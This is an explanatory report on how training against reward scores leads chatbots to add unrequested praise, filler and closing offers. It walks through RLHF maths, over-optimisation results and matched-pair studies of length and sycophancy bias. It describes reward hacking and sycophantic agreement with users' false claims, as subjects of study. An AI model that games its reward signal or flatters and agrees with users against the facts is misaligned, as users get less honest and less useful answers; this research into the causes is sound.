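# Why chatbots trained on reward scores add unrequested praise and closing offers, and what this costs users

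## What conversational padding is, and how a chatbot is trained on a reward score

Conversational padding is text in a chatbot's reply that the user did not ask for and that does not help with the request. Suppose someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT how many moons Mars has. "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos" answers the question in seven words. A padded reply might be, "Great question! Mars has fascinated astronomers for centuries, and its moons are no exception. Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. Would you like me to make a table comparing them with Earth's Moon?" This reply is 34 words long, and the extra 27 words do not help answer the question.

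Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that rate highly on a score learned from human judgements. If the people judging the answers even slightly prefer a compliment or an eager last line, training can push the model to produce more of both. This report examines whether that happens in practice and what users lose by reading the extra words.

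"Great question!" is praise. The sentence about astronomers is filler, which neither informs nor flatters the user. The last sentence is a closing offer, which proposes further work. A closing offer becomes a teaser when it hints at withheld information to make the user ask for it, as in "One of these moons is doomed, and the reason surprises most people. Want to hear it?" OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a March 2026 update to one ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, meant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". OpenAI's sample phrases include "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". The second phrase hints at nothing by itself, so OpenAI's category is somewhat wider than the definition of a teaser used here.

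Farewells can be padding too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot they trained at Meta, partly to attract heart-emoji reactions. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

### When an unrequested sentence helps

Plenty of unrequested text is useful. A workable test is whether deleting a sentence would leave this particular user worse off at their task.

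OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains many sample replies marked as good or bad. (The samples here come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, most recently in August 2026.) OpenAI asks its models to avoid uninformative or redundant text because users spend time waiting for it and reading it, and because developers generally pay for each token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. When asked for the capital of France, a model should name Paris in one sentence. The reply marked as bad mentions French cuisine, art and architecture before naming Paris.

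In other samples, by contrast, the approved reply adds a warning the user didn't request. One user asks for a list of all the weeks between two dates, and the approved reply notes that the last week runs a day past the range. Another asks for a poem with strict syllable counts, and the approved reply suggests double-checking them. Without these warnings, the user might miss an error.

Clarifying questions are harder to judge, since each one adds a turn before the user gets an answer. When a user asks for the roster of "the giants", OpenAI approves of asking which team, because San Francisco, New York and Tokyo all have one and a wrong guess would be useless. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI rejects the question "New York or Minnesota?" and prefers an answer about New York with a line inviting correction. In general, the chatbot is meant to weigh the harm of a wrong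 assumption against the annoyance of being asked. A question that a stated assumption could have replaced is close to padding, even though it looks conscientious.

OpenAI also judges a closing offer by its timing. It approves of "Anything else I can help you with?" after a user says thank you, but rejects nearly the same sentence after a user says "Talk to you later!"

Whether a closing offer is padding also depends on the user. A teacher preparing a lesson might welcome the offer of a table of moons, and might not have known that a chatbot could make one. The same offer is useless to someone settling an argument in a pub. Since the text of the offer doesn't show which kind of user is reading it, a count of closing offers is at best a rough count of padding.

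OpenAI's own sample replies show that padding can be hard to distinguish from a useful question. The company wants questions that tailor the conversation to the user's interests, "not merely to keep the conversation going". Yet one approved reply, to a user marvelling at how planets orbit the Sun, ends by asking whether this makes them wonder about other aspects of astronomy. A strict reader could call that padding, but OpenAI asked for it under a heading about curiosity, so at least some closings of this kind are deliberate.

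### From raw text to preference pairs

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The pre-trained model can write fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question about Mars, it may well continue with more quiz questions, as many web pages do.

The later stages turn this model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, using a method that became the template. The team hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, and first had them write example answers. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Companies still do this, but people no longer write all of the examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with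 sycophancy* (2025) describes training models to imitate ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

Imitation can only copy answers that somebody has already written. To go further, a developer needs a way to grade new answers, but nobody can write down a formula for a good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting human comparisons of answers. The basic unit is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which the judge thought better. Ouyang and colleagues sped up the collection by asking each labeller to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. They gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

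These judgements are noisy. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the labellers were usually judging on someone else's behalf, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. This matters for padding because whether a user welcomes an offer of a table depends on facts about the user that the labeller cannot see.

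### Fitting a reward model

The next step uses the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. This number, the reward score, estimates how much people would approve of the answer. Ouyang and colleagues started with the imitation-trained model, removed the final layer, which chooses words, and trained the model to output a score instead.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ as

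$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts: adding ten to every score would change no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

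Fitting adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The training loss for each pair is $-\ln \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, so the loss is large when the model scores the losing answer well above the winner.

Now suppose that labellers see many pairs of answers that are identical except that one of each pair ends in a closing offer, and that they choose the version with the offer 55% of the time. If the offer adds $d$ to the score, the average loss is

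$$-0.55 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.45 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.55$. Solving for $d$ gives $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. A faint preference, barely distinguishable from a coin toss in any single comparison, has become a fixed bonus of 0.2 for ending with an offer.

The reward score doesn't show which qualities of an answer produced it. A bonus of 0.2 for a closing offer looks the same as a bonus of 0.2 for a clearer explanation. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides published with Lambert's textbook, lists this among the weaknesses of preference data, noting that people judge answers on many qualities at once, that their judgements shift with context and framing, and that the reward model reduces all of this to one number.

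Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' choices and tested them on others'. The models predicted the unseen labellers' choices about 70% of the time, against 72% for the labellers they had trained on. The labellers agreed with each other only a little more often than that, so the reward model was a decent stand-in for that group of people, including their quirks.

### Training against the score

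In the last stage the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is the reinforcement learning in RLHF. It needs prompts but no fresh human labels; Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves older skills, their training maximised the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

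Here $y$ is the chatbot's answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives it, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the imitation-trained model would give it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the chatbot moves away from the imitation-trained model, and $\beta$ sets how steeply. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score after real quality has started to fall.

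Neither part of this expression accounts for the reader's time. Extra words lower the chatbot's score only if labellers marked them down and the reward model learned to do the same, or if the starting model would have been unlikely to write them, which is not the case for a polite closing offer.

The set-up also ended each conversation after a single reply, when the chatbot received its score and moved on to an unrelated prompt. Nobody had to turn down the offer of a table or read dozens of similar offers in a week, so any irritation that builds up over a conversation did not directly affect the score. The theory of optimising imperfect scores addresses how a bonus as small as 0.2 can turn into a habit under this kind of training.

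RLHF still has benefits. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and the trained models followed explicit instructions more reliably. However, Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the remaining mistakes. This shows that surplus words were already noticeable in 2022, although hedging is not the same as praise or a closing offer.

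### Several scores at once

Developers now rarely rely on one reward model. Many add rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a math answer is correct. OpenAI has described combining several weighted signals, which at one point included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues gave a helpfulness score a weight of 0.7 and a safety score a weight of 0.3. They fitted the helpfulness score to preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry model. They also added a third score, which predicted whether a user would leave a heart on the message, and gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version of the chatbot.

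The heart score uses a different kind of data: single answers, each labeled by whether the user left a heart. Users do so on roughly one message in a thousand. In a preference pair, both answers respond to the same prompt, so the reason one is preferred must lie in the answers. Heart data lacks this control. Han and colleagues noticed that people often use hearts to close a conversation on a warm note, so a goodbye can get credit just because it comes at a pleasant moment.

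### Other routes to padding

The imitation stage can produce padding on its own, so a padded reply does not prove that a reward score caused it. If the example answers open with a compliment and close with an offer, a model that copies them well will do the same before any reward model exists. When older chatbots write some of the examples, the new one can pick up their habits in the same way.

Companies also steer a finished model through its system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and users normally don't see. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational" through what it called a system prompt update. In April 2025, when its model was flattering users excessively, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous model on Monday. A company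 may also decide that it likes replies that end with a question, as some of the approved samples in the *Model Spec* do.

In 2023, some chatbots refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, and users blamed "too much RLHF". In *Over Optimization*, Lambert considers that explanation inaccurate, because the refusals also reflected system prompts and the guidelines developers had used to choose their training data. Similarly, showing that the reward score causes a chatbot to compliment every question requires an experiment that keeps the training examples and system prompts fixed and changes only what the score rewards.

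## Why maximising an imperfect score should produce padding: the theory

A reward score is an estimate, so it can be wrong about an answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, one can write it as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality for the person who asked and $e$ is the error. Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so the equation is an aid to reasoning and not something a developer can compute. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit imperfect scores, argue that the error depends partly on surface features. The traits that survive the reduction to a single number include wordiness and inflated politeness.

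Some of a reward model's error is random and shrinks as the model is fitted to more comparisons. But the model also learns any real preference labellers have for features that don't help the user, and more data won't remove that. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), on correcting biased reward models, describes surface cues that do predict the winning answer in the training data. A closing offer would be such a cue. Its bonus of 0.2 came from labellers choosing the offer 55% of the time, and ten times as many comparisons would only make the estimate of that bonus more precise.

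### How training multiplies a small bonus

Reinforcement learning maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty, and this problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible chatbot gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability $\pi_0$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that the resulting distribution, $\pi^*$, maximises the training objective. The objective equals $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the chatbot's distribution and $\pi^*$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the chatbot, and a KL divergence is never negative,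 so the objective is highest when the chatbot matches $\pi^*$ exactly.

Suppose a model ends 10% of its answers with a closing offer before reinforcement learning, so the odds of an offer are 1 to 9. If the offer adds about 0.2 to the score, training multiplies those odds by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the share of answers with an offer to about 45%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the multiplier is about 55 and the share rises to about 86%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

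| Penalty strength β | Share with an offer, starting from 10% | Share with an offer, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 36% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The labellers were close to indifferent, yet a weak penalty produces a chatbot that almost always makes the offer, because training maximises the score rather than reproducing the labellers' 55–45 split. Xiao and colleagues give the extreme case, in which 51% of people prefer one of two answers and there is no penalty. The highest-scoring chatbot then always gives the majority's answer. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) likewise notes that when $\beta = 0$, nothing in the training goal preserves the variety of the original answers.

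Training on the reward score multiplies the rate at which a model already makes closing offers. A model that never makes them will therefore not learn to make them this way, and one that seldom does needs harder training to reach the same share. If companies put closing offers into the example answers for the imitation stage, they raise the starting rate.

This simplified example allows only two kinds of answer, with and without an offer, and treats them as otherwise equal. It also assumes that the reward model learned the bonus exactly and that training reached the optimum, whereas developers work with limited data and usually stop earlier. The percentages show how large an effect a small bonus can have, but they are not a forecast for a particular chatbot.

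### When the answers differ in other ways

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption that the answers are otherwise equal. Let $p$ be the share of answers that show some behaviour before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with and without it. Training to the optimum then changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

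so the behaviour spreads only if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When training is gentle, this comes down to whether answers with the behaviour score higher on average. When training is hard, the exponential gives most of the weight to the very best-scoring answers, and a few of these can reverse the direction.

Training can therefore make closing offers more common even if the score doesn't reward them directly. If the starting model tends to put offers at the end of its most thorough answers, training that favours thoroughness will also increase the number of offers.

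Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap back to the labellers. The gap depends on the average log-odds of their choices, so a simple tally of wins can mislead. One pair of answers in which labellers reject an offer 95 to 5 cancels nearly fifteen pairs in which they favour it 55 to 45. An offer that people usually find pleasant but occasionally infuriating could therefore become less common during training.

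They tested the mechanism on sycophancy, defined narrowly as agreeing with a user's false claim. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had an ordinary chatbot write several drafts per question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. Choosing among more drafts made agreement more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, although agreeing with a falsehood is a different behaviour from adding a compliment or an offer.

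### Why padding is an easy way to raise the score

The formula applies to any behaviour that goes with a higher score, including clear explanation. The way the training works gives reasons to expect padding to do especially well, but these reasons are not mathematical proofs.

Padding fits almost any answer. A chatbot can reuse a closing offer for a question about moons, a recipe or a tax form by changing a few words, whereas earning a higher score with a better explanation requires getting something different right for every prompt. Since one set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produces all of the answers, an adjustment that makes offers likelier after one prompt will probably make them likelier after others. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that surface features spread because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization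 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides some support for this. It covers methods that train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and in its experiments smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

The score usually covers one reply. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out that a series of high-scoring replies may not make a good conversation. In their example, a chatbot helping with an article drafts an introduction and a conclusion that each look fine but don't fit together. Their main complaint, however, is that scoring replies one at a time makes chatbots too passive, because a direct answer scores better than a question that would have clarified the request.

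Single-reply scoring could discourage clarifying questions but encourage closing offers, even though the clarifying questions are the ones that save users time. A clarifying question takes the place of the answer, while a closing offer comes after a complete one, so a labeller who likes the offer can approve it without giving up the answer.

Scoring more of the conversation doesn't fix this by itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a counselling chatbot trained on whole conversations with simulated users and rewarded with the average score of its replies. It still exploited the reward model, using some of the same tricks it had learned from single replies, such as asking several questions in one message. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows, in a simplified theoretical setting, that rewarding an intermediate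 step even slightly can make it optimal to stay at that step and never reach the goal. A user's continued engagement is often an intermediate step towards solving their problem, so a score that rewarded engagement for its own sake might keep the conversation going after it had stopped being useful.

### The missing charge for the reader's time

The standard training goal has no term for the reader's time. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine that maximises an objective that includes only some of them. They prove that if the process settles down, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because the machine can keep moving resources from what the objective omits to what it includes.

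If this applied literally to chatbots, replies would grow until they used up all of the reader's time. In practice, the KL penalty and the labellers' own impatience limit the growth, but it is unclear how far the labellers' choices reflect an ordinary user's irritation.

Several research teams have added the missing charge. Wu and colleagues score a whole simulated conversation as

$$\text{task success} + \text{engagement} - \min(\lambda N, 1)$$

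where $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets the charge per token. In a study with 201 people writing documents, those who used the resulting chatbot spent 10.4% less time and reported 17.6% higher satisfaction. The training also rewarded task success and engagement, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the charge.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) lowers the score according to the number of user turns and the number of tokens in both sides' messages. This penalty is at most 0.01 points, compared with up to 1 point for success at the task. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), on training chatbots to ask better questions, subtracts a fixed amount for a question that draws out nothing new, on the grounds that it wastes a turn. A pointless closing offer wastes a turn in much the same way if the user replies to it.

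Even a small penalty on length could reverse the result of the worked example. The offer of a table comparing the moons of Mars with Earth's Moon is 13 words long. A penalty of 0.02 per word would subtract 0.26 from the answer's score, more than the 0.2 the offer adds. At $\beta = 0.1$, the share of answers with such an offer would then fall from 10% to about 6% instead of rising to 45%. The penalty would also apply to useful sentences, so a developer has to set it low enough that adding a needed warning still raises the score. That depends on the reward model scoring the warning as useful.

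### Over-optimisation

Training can add padding and still make a chatbot better overall, because it can also make the chatbot more accurate. The net effect on quality depends on which change matters more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overall quality changes as training goes on.

Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 preference pairs, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained chatbots to maximise a proxy's score, or used the proxy to pick the best of $n$ drafts, and tracked the gold score as a measure of true quality. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then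 fell.

They plotted quality against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in quality over the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ reflects how much good the proxy does early on and $b$ how much harm it does later. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gains are gone by twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and by about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so quality fell more gently. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts,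 and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Simple random error would not produce the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

points of quality. With equal amounts of quality and noise, that is half a point. Noise of this kind wastes effort, but quality keeps rising.

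Noise that breaks these assumptions could still make quality fall, but Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be that training pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores are less reliable. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and training then pushes answers to lengths at which longer is no longer better. Alternatively, length may have gone with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case adding words to answers doesn't improve them even at ordinary lengths. They didn't measure length in these experiments, but they mention having seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

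At any given distance from the starting model, chatbots trained with the KL penalty were no better than those trained without it, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have worsened it. This suggests that length is only one of the features involved.

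Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use up. Past a certain distance, further training brings no benefit unless the developer also collects more data, and the data helps very slowly. By this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a tenth.

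These curves can miss padding because they measure only the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data. If the gold model gives higher scores to responses with closing offers, every added offer counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out mismatches between the labels and what people want, and the 55–45 preference for offers is such a mismatch.

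Padding may also appear well before measured quality peaks. Raising the share of replies that end with an offer from 10% to 45% requires a KL divergence of about 0.4, roughly the same as keeping the best of three drafts. The largest best-of-$n$ test reached a divergence of about 10. A developer who stopped training when measured quality was highest could still release a chatbot that ends nearly half its replies with an offer.

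### What the theory leaves open

The formula multiplies whatever goes with approval, whether that is a compliment, an apology or a joke, so the theory doesn't predict any particular kind of padding. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* (Lambert) lists opening with "Certainly!", hedging and apologising too much among the typical signs of over-optimised early chatbots. Rewarding heart reactions gave Meta's chatbot a habit of saying goodbye, while a reward for long conversations would presumably favour invitations to continue. Training can also make answers curter. If labellers chose the answer without a closing offer 55% of the time, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would cut offers from 10% of answers to about 1.5%.

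This flexibility makes it easy to explain too much. Someone who sees a chatbot flattering its users can always suppose that the labellers liked flattery. Testing the theory requires measuring the score gap first and then checking whether the behaviour moves in the predicted direction, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement.

Several results would count against this explanation of padding. Labellers and reward models might be indifferent to praise and closing offers, or dislike them, when the rest of the answer stays the same. Padding might be just as common after the imitation stage as after reinforcement learning, which would suggest that the example answers cause it. Padding might not increase as the penalty weakens, even though the reward model gives it a bonus. The strongest evidence against the explanation would come from removing only that bonus from the score and finding that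 the retrained chatbot pads as much as before.

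## Do reward models and human raters prefer padded answers? Tests with matched pairs

Whether training makes a chatbot add compliments or closing offers depends on how the reward model scores answers that contain them. A matched-pair test measures the effect of one such feature by comparing two versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. The experimenter checks which version the reward model scores higher and which version people choose. Comparing ordinary answers cannot isolate the effect, because answers that end with an offer may also be more thorough or better written, and either could explain a higher score.

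### How the test works

A language model asked to lengthen an answer will also change its wording and leave traces of its own style, and a reward model might respond to those changes instead of the added length. To control for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate a feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so both versions carried traces of GPT-4o's editing.

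The researchers tested 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (putting the answer in a list), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about language-processing research.

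Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie, and the majority decided. Most judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because these required expertise. Four public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, then scored the same pairs. Three chatbots (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also picked a winner in each pair. Chatbots' choices matter because developers use them as a cheap substitute for human preference labels.

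For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people prefer that version and 0 otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the exaggerated version wins. A reward model's skew should match people's, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. A reward model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated if it favours the exaggerated version in different pairs than people do.

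Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. People slightly disfavored the exaggerated versions (having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models clearly favored them (+0.36).

### Longer answers

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in 33.7%. The human figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, because 89 length pairs remained after Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and split votes. Chance is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap.

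These longer versions contained some new information as well as padding. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but in the sample pair, about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. The pairs therefore test wordiness in general. People still chose the shorter version about twice as often, even though the longer one may have told them slightly more.

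In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found that people tended to choose the longer of two answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons released by Anthropic. The most likely reason this differs from the matched-pair results is that longer answers in ordinary preference data often contain more information, whereas the matched pairs hold most of the information fixed.

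Saito and colleagues mainly studied GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but when they had chosen the shorter one, it often picked the longer answer. On a measure based on the difference in accuracy between these cases, where zero means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The study used ordinary pairs instead of answers rewritten to match, so it relies on the human choices to separate length bias from differences in quality.

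Saito and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zheng and colleagues that comes closer to testing pure padding. Zheng's team lengthened list answers, such as examples of round fruits, by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the repetitive list above the original more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. Even in 2023, a stronger judge could reject crude repetition and still favour longer answers in general. These models are now several generations old, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was also one of the features on which their 2025 chatbot judges differed most from people.

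In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) suggest how a reward model might come to rely on length. For each of two preference datasets, they trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets, with each pair in 20 subsets and absent from the other 5. They could then compare how well the model predicted a human choice it had seen in training with how well it predicted the same choice when it was new.

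When people had preferred the longer or more complex answer, the reward models tended to predict that choice correctly without having been trained on it. When people had preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word, the reward models often had to memorise the case to predict it. On unfamiliar pairs they relied on length. The analysis finds associations but does not test them by changing the answers. The main reward model had only 1 billion parameters, although a reduced version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions. If the pattern holds more widely, it makes over-optimisation worse, because training leads a chatbot to produce answers unfamiliar to the reward model.

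### A reward model that scores the short answer highest

Not every reward model behaves this way. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models at Meta to give a meaningful score after every token of an answer, not only at the end as ordinary reward models do. Each score estimates the final score, so a jump or a drop shows which words helped or hurt.

Nikulkov used one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, to score several answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" got the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the score fell during the two uninformative opening words and rose sharply at "Rome", but ended lower than for "Rome" alone. In "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score dropped after "Rome" and only partly recovered once it was clear that the addition was true. In a similar test, the prompt asked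 for the first 10 Fibonacci numbers, and a reward model trained by the same method gave an answer a lower score for continuing to an eleventh.

These examples cover only a handful of answers, and surplus words are easiest to recognise when a question has a one-word answer. They are still informative, because Nikulkov trained a reward model on the same public preference pairs used for all four reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Training on that data evidently does not make a reward model favour extra words every time. The length bias of some other recent reward models has also shrunk or reversed, so the 60.1% figure describes four particular models and may not hold for the ones companies use today.

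### Flattery and agreement

The three chatbots used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did or, if anything, slightly less often.

This does not fit well with the simple account that chatbots learn flattery because reward models score it highly. It suggests that labels produced by chatbots are more of a concern. If a developer had GPT-4o or a similar model choose between answers, and its choices followed this pattern, the resulting preference pairs would favour sycophantic answers by three to one or more. A reward model fitted to those pairs would learn a bonus of at least $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, which is more than five times the bonus of 0.2 in the earlier example of closing offers.

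The reward models matched people's average but not their individual choices. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the human votes were also close to random. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The average for sycophancy was 74.1%, and three people voting at random would average 75%. The people in this study either had no strong preference about the sycophantic versions or disagreed with one another about them, so the reward models had no settled human view to match.

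The rewrites also mix praise with agreement. GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer "more agreeable with the user" by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, and the sample rewrite includes both "your insightful question" and "You're absolutely right". The difference matters for padding because, in an answer about whether modern art is lazy, agreement changes what the user learns, while a compliment only delays it. Since all the questions for this feature stated an opinion, the test doesn't cover the most common kind of empty praise, a "Great question!" before a plain factual answer.

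Older research on sycophancy has the same limitation, because it is mostly about agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

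Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the strongest preferences in this data were about as small as the 55–45 split in the example of closing offers. In theory, a preference of that size is enough to change a chatbot's habits if the KL penalty is weak.

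In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared answers that agreed with a user's misconception with answers that corrected it, across 266 misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a short correction 95% of the time. That figure doesn't measure a preference for agreement alone, because the agreeing answers were also more detailed and polished. Each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts, while the short corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. People also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot.

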